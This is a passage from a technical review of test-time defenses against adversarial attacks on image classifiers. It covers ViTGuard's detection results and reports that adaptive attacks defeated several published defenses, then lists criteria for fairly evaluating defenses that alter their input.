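A system can also reject suspicious images instead of repairing them. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) hides half of an image's patches, reconstructs them with MAE, and runs the original and the reconstruction through the ViT classifier. It flags the image as adversarial if the two differ greatly in attention or in the class token's features. Against attackers unaware of the detector, it separated clean and attacked images almost perfectly in many tests. Sun and colleagues then designed an attack that tries to fool the classifier while keeping those differences small. On CIFAR-100, this attack succeeded on 55.8% of images without the detector. With the detector, it succeeded on 24.3% when the threshold rejected 1% of clean images, and on 6.7% when it rejected 5%. The attack was weak even without the detector, since ordinary PGD had left the same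 kind of classifier with 0.01% accuracy. The reconstruction takes 2.4 milliseconds per image, twelve times as long as the classification.

### When the figures are comparable

Test-time defenses have a poor record under independent testing. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on each input, and all nine had lower robust accuracy than first reported. The robust accuracy of one defense, which purified inputs using a label-free task, fell from 51.02% to 3.7%. Four of the nine made an already robust classifier less robust. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that three existing defenses brought no significant improvement in the worst case and could reduce robustness.

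A defense that alters its input should pass the following test before anyone compares its accuracy with that of an adversarially trained model:

- The attacker has the same budget on the same dataset, measured on the image before the defense changes it.
- The attacker knows the whole system, including the autoencoder, the prompts and the cluster centers, but not the random draws for the final prediction.
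- The attack aims at the final prediction and computes gradients through every step, with a smooth substitute wherever a step has no useful derivative.
- The attacker averages gradients over random draws, and adds draws and steps until accuracy stops falling.
- The evaluation also includes gradient-free attacks and perturbations computed on the undefended classifier, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all.

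Plain AutoAttack doesn't meet these conditions because, as Croce and colleagues point out, it isn't designed for defenses that adapt at test time. For a similar reason, RobustBench excludes randomized models and models that optimize during inference. Each such defense therefore needs its own attack.
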